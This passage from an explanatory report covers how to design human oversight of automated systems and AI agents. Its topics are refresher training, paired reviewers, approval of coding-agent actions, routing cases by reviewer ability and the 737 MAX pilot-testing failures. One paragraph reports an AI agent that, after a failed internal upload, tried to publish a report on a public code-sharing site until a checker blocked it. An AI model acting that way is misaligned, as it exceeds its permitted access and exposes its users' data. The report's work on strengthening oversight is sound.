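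An overseer's ability to understand a problem may fade before the ability to act on it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew may have been more likely to lose these skills. A refresher that only practises taking the controls could therefore miss the skills that most need practice.

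Refresher schedules vary by profession. International rules require airline pilots to pass two proficiency checks a year. EU rules require airport X-ray screeners to spend at least six hours on image recognition every six months, and US reactor operators take an operating test every year. These intervals are useful starting points, but they don't show how quickly a particular overseer forgets.

A designer can find a better refresher interval by testing people one, three and six months after training. Suppose the required detection rate is 80 per cent. Someone who finishes training at 90 per cent and loses 2 points a month needs a refresher after five months, while a colleague who finishes at 86 per cent and loses 3 points a month needs one after two. An annual course would leave both below the standard for more than half the year. Scheduling short sessions individually would cost less than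 retraining everyone every two months. Regular work without the automation can also maintain skill, provided it is safe.

### When two overseers are better than one

Pairing overseers can make up for weaknesses that selection and training leave behind. Suppose each of two people misses 20 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If the faults that one person misses tend to be the ones the other misses too, the result is

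share both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share that each person misses and r is the correlation between their misses. If p is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12 per cent.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Chance that the second person catches a fault the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
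| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A designer can use test faults to measure the correlation between two overseers' misses. If each overseer misses 40 faults out of 200, and 24 of those are the same, both miss 12 per cent of the faults and the correlation is 0.5. A designer who counted only individual misses could not distinguish this pair from one in which both miss 4 per cent.

**Shared blind spots.** Two overseers' misses can be correlated even if they never communicate, because some faults are harder for everyone. Suppose four fifths of faults are easy and each person misses 5 per cent of them, while the rest are hard and each person misses 80 per cent. Each person misses 20 per cent of all faults, and both miss 13 per cent (0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8²), a correlation of 0.56. Nearly all the faults that both miss are hard ones. A third overseer with the same training and display would add little, so the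 designer should make the hard faults easier to see or add someone with different knowledge or a different source of information.

**Leaving the checking to the other person.** People may also check less because they have a partner. Suppose each would catch 80 per cent of faults alone, but in a pair each looks at only 60 per cent of the items. Each then catches 48 per cent of the faults and misses 52 per cent. Even if their misses are independent, the pair misses 27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for one person working alone. With these figures, the pair is better than a single overseer only if each looks at more than about 69 per cent of the items.

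This concern is realistic. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to AI-assisted hiring and found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) found that two-person simulator crews made about as many errors from following automation as pilots flying alone. A second person in Uber's test car might have prevented the crash in Tempe, but only if both people had kept watching.

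The AI Act requires a pair of overseers in one case, when a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example by recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must verify the identification separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses. A person who sees a colleague's answer first may just agree with it, so each should record an answer before seeing the other's. The employer should also measure their performance individually. Even when they work separately, they see the same photograph, so they may both misjudge it if it is blurred.

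The best way to pair overseers depends on what the pair is meant to guard against, as an example from aviation shows. Mallia (2025), in *Increased Max Age for Pilots Proposed*, reports that the airlines would have required any pilot over 65 to fly with a colleague under 65. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a younger pilot has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing on a flight and an older pilot has twice that chance. If these events are independent, both pilots collapse on 4 flights in a trillion when both are older and 2 in a trillion when one is younger. For sudden illness, having two pilots matters far more than their ages. A younger colleague would help more if both older pilots were likely to be slow in the same emergency, which simulator tests of the actual crew could show.

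### When a weaker overseer helps a stronger one

A weak overseer adds something to a strong one by catching faults that the strong one misses. When two people miss different shares of faults, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

share both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If the strong overseer misses 10 per cent of errors, the weak one misses 40 per cent, and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, then 6.9 per cent of errors get past both. Pairing the strong overseer with another who also misses 10 per cent, but whose misses correlate at 0.7 with the first's, would let 7.3 per cent through. The weaker colleague is slightly more useful because that person notices different things. At a correlation of about 0.41, the weaker overseer misses everything the stronger one misses and adds nothing.

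These figures assume that either person can stop the system, which leads to more false alarms. If the strong overseer wrongly stops 2 per cent of normal items and the weak one 10 per cent, together they stop nearly 12 per cent when their mistakes are independent. Requiring both to agree before stopping would reduce false alarms, but the pair would miss 46 per cent of faults if their misses are independent, far more than the strong overseer alone. A compromise is to let the weaker person raise a concern and have the stronger one look again. If the stronger person accepts only half the correct concerns, the pair gets only half the benefit, so the designer should track how often valid concerns are dismissed.

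Two people can also divide the work according to their strengths. For example, if one person notices 99 per cent of faults and alerts a colleague who corrects 99 per cent in time, together they could correct 98 per cent, provided that passing on the warning takes almost no time. They should practise the handover together, because a delay of a few seconds could use up the whole takeover buffer.

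## Designing the review of AI decisions and AI agents for reviewers of mixed ability

People who check an AI system's loan decisions or an AI agent's code rarely have to respond within seconds, because the system can usually wait. Their reaction speed therefore matters much less than a driver's. Knowledge of the subject, time to read the work and willingness to object to it matter more.

### What carries over from driving

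The method for setting a driver's time limit also works for reviewers if reading time replaces takeover time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent wrote 2,400 words on average after each instruction, and a typical session had about four instructions. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need 40 minutes to read the whole session. Someone who reads half as fast would need 80 minutes, and would have to skim if the company allowed only 45.

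| In a car | In the review of AI work | What changes for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Time to read and judge a case | Measure it in minutes, separately for each type of case |
| Time budget | Deadline for the decision | Set one only if delay does harm |
| Takeover request | Request for approval | Requests may come hundreds of times a day, so people answer them out of habit |
| Stopping at the roadside | Pausing before the action | The pause is safe, but unanswered requests pile up |

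Some reviews are still urgent, such as those meant to stop payments to a fraudster, but others can happen long after the event. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from studying results over days or weeks to retrain or redesign the system. Slower review suits careful people who read slowly, though it can only prevent future harm.

### Work that reviewers cannot redo

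The surest way to check an answer is to work it out again, but few reviewers can do this with the longest tasks that agents now complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half of the time. Length here means the time skilled people need for the task, and the agent may finish much sooner. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives METR's estimate for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, as nearly five hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. A reviewer with an hour to spare can't repeat even five hours of skilled work, but somebody has to check the result because the agent still fails at half of the tasks of that length.

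Such figures are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Their growth rate hardly changed, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The low end would still be about 12 hours.

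Reviewers who cannot judge code can still check whether the result does what it should. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce. The accountant can catch a month-end case that the script handles wrongly.

Reviewing AI work is harder when no test can settle whether the work is good. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. An employer could therefore assign less experienced reviewers to work that an automatic test can largely check, and keep its experts for work that needs judgement.

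### Differences among doctors who use AI

Radiologists differ greatly in skill, but their experience is a poor predictor of who will benefit from AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, had 140 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, giving a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings. Without AI, individual radiologists detected between 20.0 and 92.7 per cent of the abnormalities. AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease.

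Yu and colleagues tried to predict these changes from years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. None of the three was a useful predictor, alone or combined. In the combined model, the half of the radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the other half by 0.09. With perfect prediction, the two halves would have differed by 0.83 points. The AI's accuracy mattered more, since radiologists did worse when its predictions were wrong.

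Radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict how much the AI helped them either. Measuring skill and benefit on the same cases can make weaker radiologists falsely appear to benefit more. Suppose a radiologist's usual error is 10 points, but bad luck raises it to 13 on the test without AI. On the same X-rays with an AI that makes no difference, the error will probably be about 10 again, and the AI will seem to have helped by 3 points. Radiologists who were unusually lucky without AI will seem to have been harmed. Yu and colleagues found this false pattern when they used the same cases for both measurements, and avoided it by using separate sets. An employer deciding who should get an AI aid could easily make the mistake of using the same cases for both.

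Experience seems to help when the AI is wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 per cent to 45.5 per cent, which is still less than half.

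The two studies are compatible, because an aid that is usually right hides most of the difference in how people handle its mistakes. The figures from Dratsch and colleagues show how this works:

overall accuracy = share of suggestions that are right × accuracy when right + share that are wrong × accuracy when wrong

If 30 per cent of the AI's suggestions are wrong, as in the later mammograms, the inexperienced group gets 62 per cent of cases right and the very experienced group 71 per cent. If only 2 per cent are wrong, the figures are 79 and 82 per cent, and a study of average benefit could easily miss that 3-point gap. The gap is still 26 points in the cases the AI gets wrong, so a designer should report accuracy on those cases separately.

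A smaller experiment on brain scans supports the point about experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak bulges in blood vessels, and the AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as one. Inexperienced readers rated these harmless cases as unremarkable 63 per cent of the time without AI and 23 per cent with it. The rate fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced ones. Each group made only 30 such ratings in each condition, so the absence of any drop among the most experienced readers may be due to chance.

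Reviewers sometimes recognise that an AI is wrong and follow it anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors categorised breast images and then chose how to manage the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainee had chosen the correct category, the trainee still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4 per cent of cases. More training in reading images would not have helped in those cases. A designer should record both the reviewer's judgement and the final action, because a gap between them suggests that the reviewer lacks confidence or authority.

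### How people approve an AI agent's actions

Coding agents let each user choose between approving every action and letting the agent run. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

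Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but an interruption does not always mean the user caught a mistake. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. All of them had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day.

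A later experiment directly tested whether people catch dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command. Most commands are harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company then paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

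An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but people would have been asked about every command.

Anthropic used this experiment to justify a change to its own product. The testers had no real projects to protect and might have been more careful with their own files. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether a few people would catch most dangerous commands. An employer would have to test each reviewer several times to find out.

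The checker hands control back to the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then has to approve actions one by one in the most troublesome sessions, possibly after hours of work. A safer design might pause the session and send it to someone who has not been approving requests all day.

Job titles are a poor guide to how well reviewers can direct an agent. In its analysis of the 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had an AI model rate each user's expertise in the specific task, so a senior engineer could count as a beginner in an unfamiliar programming language. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for others. However, the model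 rated expertise from the same transcripts it used to judge success, and a session that goes well may make its user look more expert.

These results suggest training reviewers to a working knowledge of each kind of task before trying to make anyone a master of one.

### What a better interface can fix

Reviewers often cannot read every case. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people from psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI system had graded, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many of them checked one answer after another and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for undeserved points where they knew the AI was weak, or concentrated on borderline grades.

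The participants asked for a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other reviewers and the AI. A review method that meets these preferences may not catch more errors. For example, some participants concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which would leave the difficult ones unchecked.

A later study by Faas and several of the same colleagues, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors of a statistics course with 159 students for a whole semester. Each week the tutors read conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and commented on how it should have behaved. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

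In week 9 the researchers added a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing interesting ones with other tutors, an inbox with feedback on the tutors' comments, and ways to save conversations for later and to message students. They also updated the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier comments. The tutors most valued the filter, which made the work more varied, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. They still doubted that their comments mattered, probably because the comments had led to only one update.

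The study lasted three months, but the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. The researchers did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. A filter could lower the number caught if tutors use it to avoid dull conversations where errors are common. A designer could assign half of each reviewer's cases at random and let the reviewer choose the rest.

The tutors also disagreed about what counted as a mistake. One noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and wanted the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this, because somebody in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. Until someone does, nobody can say which tutor is more accurate, so an employer who wants to assign cases by ability must first write down what counts as an error.

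### Assigning cases by ability

If the standard is fixed, an employer can send each case to the reviewer most likely to judge it correctly. Machine-learning researchers call the general approach "learning to defer". A system learns from past cases when to answer by itself and when to pass a case to a person. When several people are available, it also has to choose among them.

The employer first divides cases into types and uses test faults to estimate how often each reviewer catches errors of each type. A risk score then estimates how likely each new case is to be wrong. Finally, the system chooses the assignment with the fewest expected misses that keeps everyone within their capacity:

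expected misses = sum over all cases of (chance that the case is wrong × chance that its reviewer misses the error)

If some errors are worse than others, each term can also include the size of the loss.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and three reviewers catch 90, 70 and 40 per cent of the errors they review. If each reviewer gets a random third of the decisions, together they miss about 6.7 errors, and the weakest reviewer is responsible for 60 per cent of those. Now suppose a risk score picks out 300 decisions that contain 16 of the 20 errors. The strongest reviewer takes these, and the other two split the remaining 700 equally.

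| Assignment | Missed by the strongest reviewer | Missed by the middle reviewer | Missed by the weakest reviewer | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal random shares | 0.7 of 6.7 errors | 2.0 of 6.7 | 4.0 of 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 300 riskiest cases to the strongest | 1.6 of 16 errors | 0.6 of 2 | 1.2 of 2 | 3.4 |

Routing halves the number of missed errors without making anyone more skilled. The weakest reviewer still handles 350 cases, but few of these contain errors.

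Routing cases by type can help even when no reviewer is better overall. Suppose one reviewer catches 90 per cent of wrong payments and 50 per cent of wrong contracts, while another catches 60 and 80 per cent. If the two kinds of error are equally common, both reviewers catch 70 per cent overall. With ten errors of each kind, they would miss six on average if cases were assigned at random, but three if the first reviewer checked the payments and the second checked the contracts.

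### How routing goes wrong

The benefit depends heavily on the risk score. If the 300 riskiest cases contain h of the 20 errors, the three reviewers miss

0.1 × h + 0.45 × (20 − h) = 9 − 0.35 × h

where 0.45 is the average share of errors that the two weaker reviewers miss. A useless score would put 6 errors in the 300 cases, and the reviewers would then miss 6.9, slightly more than with equal shares. A score based on the AI system's own confidence is particularly risky, because it sends confident mistakes to the people least able to catch them. The employer should check a random sample of the supposedly safe cases to see how many errors they contain.

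Routing can also overload the strongest reviewer. Suppose a risky case takes 6 minutes to check and an ordinary one takes 2. The strongest reviewer then has 30 hours of work, and the others have less than 12 hours each. If fatigue lowers the strongest reviewer's catch rate from 90 to about 70 per cent, routing is no better than dividing the cases equally.

The employer should therefore limit each reviewer's working time rather than their number of cases. If all three work the same 18 hours, the strongest can take about 178 of the risky cases. The middle reviewer takes the other 122 and some ordinary cases, and the weakest takes the remaining ordinary cases. If errors are spread evenly within the risky and ordinary groups, the team misses about 5 errors, which is more than 3.4 but fewer than 6.7.

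Judging reviewers' ability from a few cases can lead to work being assigned to the wrong person. A reviewer who really catches 70 per cent of errors has about a 15 per cent chance of catching at least nine of ten test faults, which would make them look as good as the strongest reviewers. Real errors are too rare to correct that mistake quickly. Dividing cases into more types makes the problem worse, because even ten test faults for each of five types means 50 per reviewer.

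One remedy is to pull each estimate towards the group average until there is more evidence, as Yu and colleagues did with their estimates of how much AI helped each radiologist:

adjusted catch rate = (faults caught + k × group average) ÷ (faults shown + k)

The number k is how many test faults the group average counts for, and it should be larger if reviewers are known to be similar. With k = 10 and a group average of 67 per cent, someone who catches nine of ten test faults gets an estimate of 78 per cent, and someone who catches 90 of 100 gets 88 per cent.

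Estimates of reviewers' ability also go out of date. A reviewer who gets only easy cases has little chance to learn or show improvement. Sending some risky cases to weaker reviewers would help with both, but would let more errors through unless the strongest reviewer also checks those cases. Test faults are a safer way to keep the estimates current. The strongest reviewer needs some variety too, because a day of only suspicious cases may be as wearing as the repetition that the tutors disliked.

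### Pausing and asking less often

An employer with a single reviewer, or someone using an agent at home, has nobody else to route cases to. The system can still adapt to slow or inexperienced people by pausing until they answer. Anthropic's analysis of nearly a million actions by agents suggests that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Pausing only before irreversible actions would mean about eight pauses per 1,000 actions. But an AI model classified the actions without seeing everything that happened afterwards, and a reversible mistake can also do harm if nobody notices it.

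Pausing gives a slow reviewer enough time for one case but not necessarily for all of them. If agents make 12 requests an hour, a reviewer who needs 3 minutes for each is busy for 36 minutes an hour. One who needs 6 minutes can answer only 10 an hour and has 16 waiting after eight hours. That reviewer will probably start approving requests without reading them, so the system should start fewer tasks when the queue grows, or pass some requests to a colleague.

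Fewer requests also leave more time to read each one. Users of Claude Code rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual requests. People make about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry them out. Someone who can't read a command may well know whether the plan makes sense. However, people may reject a plan only because they prefer a different one, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they catch more errors by reviewing plans.

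An agent may depart from a plan after a reviewer has approved it. Within Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic checker blocked the attempt to publish and asked the user what to do. A reviewer could reasonably have approved the original plan, so an agent should ask for approval again whenever it changes where data goes, what access it needs or what it will delete. It should state the consequence in ordinary words, such as "this will make the report public".

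The agent can also ask questions when it is unsure, which helps people who would not notice a problem themselves. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment. A designer can test whether the agent asks when it should by giving it tasks with a known ambiguity and counting how often it asks before acting.

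### Explaining and escalating

Reviewers with different amounts of knowledge need different explanations. A request to approve a payment could begin with one sentence on what will happen, then show the invoice and the reason for paying it, and end with the full record of the agent's actions. A beginner can start with the sentence, and an expert can go straight to the record.

The reviewers who most need the evidence may never open it. Fluent explanations may also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this concern as plausible but not directly tested by the studies it reviews. For risky cases, the system could require every reviewer to look at one decisive piece of evidence, such as the bank details on the original invoice. The evidence should come directly from the source, because a summary written by the agent may repeat the agent's mistake.

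Some tutors also enjoyed the explanations because they learned from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues caution that reviewers who learn the subject from the system they are checking may become less able to judge it independently. New reviewers should therefore learn from cases with known answers before they learn from the AI.

Escalation lets reviewers send cases they can't judge to someone better able to judge them. Gaube and colleagues describe an operator who monitors individual outputs and a domain expert who reviews the borderline ones. In the routing example, the weakest reviewer has 350 ordinary cases containing 2 errors, and misses 1.2 of those errors. Suppose this reviewer escalates half of the errors they would have missed, along with a tenth of the correct cases. If the strongest reviewer still catches 90 per cent of the errors they receive, the number missed falls to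 about 0.7, but the strongest reviewer has about 35 extra cases to review.

Escalation fails when reviewers are confidently wrong, because they see no reason to ask for help. It also fails when asking makes them look incompetent or when the expert takes days to answer. An employer can check for these problems by planting a few cases that are too hard for the reviewer and counting how many the reviewer escalates. A reviewer who approves them all needs training in recognising such cases or a rule that escalates them automatically. If reviewers recognise the hard cases but approve them anyway, the employer should make objecting as quick as approving and thank reviewers for objecting, even when the AI was right.

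## Testing the design on people like those who will use it

A designer who has set time limits, chosen overseers and divided up their work can still only predict how those people will respond when something fails. Boeing predicted how pilots would respond to failures on its 737 MAX airliner, but its tests left out much of what the pilots would face. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

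### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they pushed the nose up. Boeing added an automatic function to counteract this, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how it worked:

1. Two sensors measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.
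2. If either reading passed a threshold while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.
3. When the reading fell again, MCAS moved the tail back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.
5. To stop it altogether, pilots could cut off the tail's electric motor with two other switches and then adjust the tail by hand.

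A single sensor that read too high could therefore start a cycle of repeated pushes. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and immediately counter it with the normal controls. If the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure. The assessment also assumed that none of this would need exceptional skill or strength. Guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed these assumptions. Because of them, Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and the rating determined how strict the design requirements were.

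Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. It moved the simulated tail directly, at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause the tail to move. In flight, the same fault also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Unlike the pilots in the simulator, who had one clear problem to solve, airline pilots had to handle several at once, with different checklists.

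Three crews faced this combination, and the first landed safely. That crew countered several pushes before noticing that the aircraft was moving its own tail. The captain cut off the electric motor, switched it back on, and cut it off again when the problem returned almost at once. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight.

A different Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft on its next flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew kept countering it with the switches on the control wheel but did not fully counter the last few pushes, and all 189 people on board died.

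On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the captain partly countered the first push and fully countered the second. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, apparently used them. The aircraft was still nose-heavy, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board, the electric motor was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

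The NTSB concluded that the crews responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. It faulted the assumptions because nobody had tested them against the full set of alerts, and it did not judge the pilots' skill. The first crew showed that recovery was feasible, in the terms of the nuclear guide on manual actions, but nobody had shown that it was reliable. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It also asked for cockpit displays that show pilots which action is most urgent.

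### Why test pilots are poor stand-ins

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) summarises an international review that looked into the history of the assumption that pilots would respond immediately. Under FAA guidance, test pilots were to allow one second to recognise a malfunction and one to three seconds to react. Manufacturers seem to have turned this into a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. The reviewers found no studies to support the figure. They also pointed out that a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none.

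An experiment in Shanghai suggests how much it can matter who tests a design. In *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) put eight test pilots and eight airline pilots through three emergencies in an Airbus A320 simulator. When an alert signaled the problem, the two groups responded about equally fast, taking about 4 seconds for a wind-shear warning and about 5 for a jammed tail.

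In the third emergency, the airspeed reading became false without an alert, so the pilots had to notice for themselves that it did not match the aircraft's behaviour. The test pilots took 23.4 seconds on average to respond, and the airline pilots took 42.6. If the times follow bell curves, 99 per cent of the test pilots could meet a time limit of about 38 seconds, but only about a quarter of the airline pilots could. These figures are rough because each group had only eight people. The test pilots also had more flying hours, so their training may not explain the whole difference.

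### Whom the aviation industry now recommends

After the crashes, the US transportation secretary set up a committee to review how the FAA certifies aircraft. The committee's report, the Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), called for tests with several failures at once and "trained pilots who reflect the anticipated end-users of the product", but did not explain how to choose the pilots. In December 2025 the manufacturers' association GAMA responded with guidance, *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025). The guidance is voluntary, and the chairman of the working group that wrote it is from Boeing.

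| Aspect | GAMA's recommendation for certification tests |
|---|---|
| Number | Three to five crews, and more than three for novel, complex or highly integrated designs |
| Training | A suitable licence and enough practice that lack of training can't explain a mistake, without hinting at the failure to come |
| Experience | Some pilots near the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and some with more than 3,000; both captains and first officers |
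| Language and culture | Where practicable, at least two or three backgrounds, if these could affect the result |
| Physique | Where reach or access matters, people near 5 ft 2 in and 6 ft 3 in (157 and 191 cm) |
| Independence | Nobody who helped develop the design or the test scenarios |

GAMA ranks airline pilots first for certification tests and the manufacturer's own development test pilots last. It recommends against selecting pilots by age alone, because older pilots tend to have more experience. It also warns that repeated simulated disasters can tire airline pilots, shake their confidence or teach them responses that would be wrong in the aircraft they normally fly.

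The advice on training suits airlines, which have to train their pilots, but carmakers should be careful with it. If most buyers never open the manual, a test with well-briefed drivers will make the car look safer than it is.

### What US regulators have changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. By the FAA's (2021) summary, the Act bars the agency from approving a new or amended type of airliner unless the manufacturer has allowed for realistic pilot response times in abnormal situations. The manufacturer must base these times on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of scientific consensus. The Act does not set a new figure to replace the old four seconds.

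This ban takes effect only the day after the FAA issues regulations based on an expert review of such assumptions. Another section of the Act gave the FAA a year to change its policy on evaluations by working pilots. In these evaluations, manufacturers must use pilots with varying levels of experience from airlines expected to fly the aircraft.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since 26 September 2024, mostly concerns hidden technical failures. Its accompanying guidance covers how to identify and justify the assumptions in a safety assessment. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, but none of the seven from the 737 MAX report. A manufacturer that needs a realistic response time therefore still has to measure one.

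### Running the test

The same method works for a car, a control room or an AI agent:

1. List everyone who will oversee the system.
2. Recruit enough people from the weak end of that list.
3. Give them the training that real users will get, and no more.
4. Make the failure a surprise.
5. Simulate the cause of the failure, with every alarm it would set off.
6. Fix the pass mark before the first session.
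7. Report the slowest responses and each subgroup as well as the average.

The list of test participants should describe abilities and circumstances as well as ages and job titles. For a car, it might include new drivers, people who are hard of hearing, people who read the car's language slowly and people driving home from a night shift. The weakest overseer may differ from task to task, so the designer needs some people who are weak at noticing, some who are weak at understanding and some who are weak at acting. A short screening test can find them. People who tire easily in a simulator should get shorter sessions rather than be left out, because they are among the people the test is for.

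If weak overseers make up more of the test than of the real population, the designer has to correct for this when calculating the overall result. Suppose half of 100 participants come from the slowest fifth of users. Five of these 50 fail, and none of the others do. The raw failure rate is 5 per cent, but the estimate for all users is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0, or 2 per cent. The report should include both the 2 per cent estimate for all users and the 10 per cent failure rate among the slowest fifth.

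Participants are hard to surprise because people who come to a simulator expect trouble. Several uneventful runs beforehand help. In a two-person crew, one member can be an actor who knows the script. GAMA accepts this if the regulator agrees. As in takeover experiments, the designer should report each participant's first failure separately from later ones.

Even then, the measured times will probably be too short. David Woods, an engineering professor quoted in Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, thinks a response that takes 5 to 10 seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in reality. A designer can double the slowest times and check whether any takeover buffer remains.

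A test of competing alarms should compare two groups facing the same failure. One group gets a single clear symptom, as in Boeing's simulator, and the other gets all the competing alarms at once. If the second group is much slower, the designer should work on the alarms before working on training. For a clerk who oversees an AI agent, a realistic version of the second group's test might be a fraud alert that arrives while a dozen routine requests are waiting for approval.

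The pass mark has to be set before testing because people under commercial pressure may otherwise find reasons to excuse a failure. Someone independent should also run the sessions. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the regulator was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again.

The final report should give the median, 95th percentile and slowest response times, and count people who never responded as failures. It should also describe what the slowest people were doing during the delay, since someone who was reading the wrong checklist needs a different remedy from someone who did not hear the alarm.

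### How many people the test needs

Suppose the designer has decided that at least 95 per cent of overseers must succeed, a choice that depends on how good the fallback is. If the true share is p, the chance that n people chosen at random all succeed is pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and n = 59, this is 4.8 per cent. If all 59 succeed, the designer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of such people would. The general rule is

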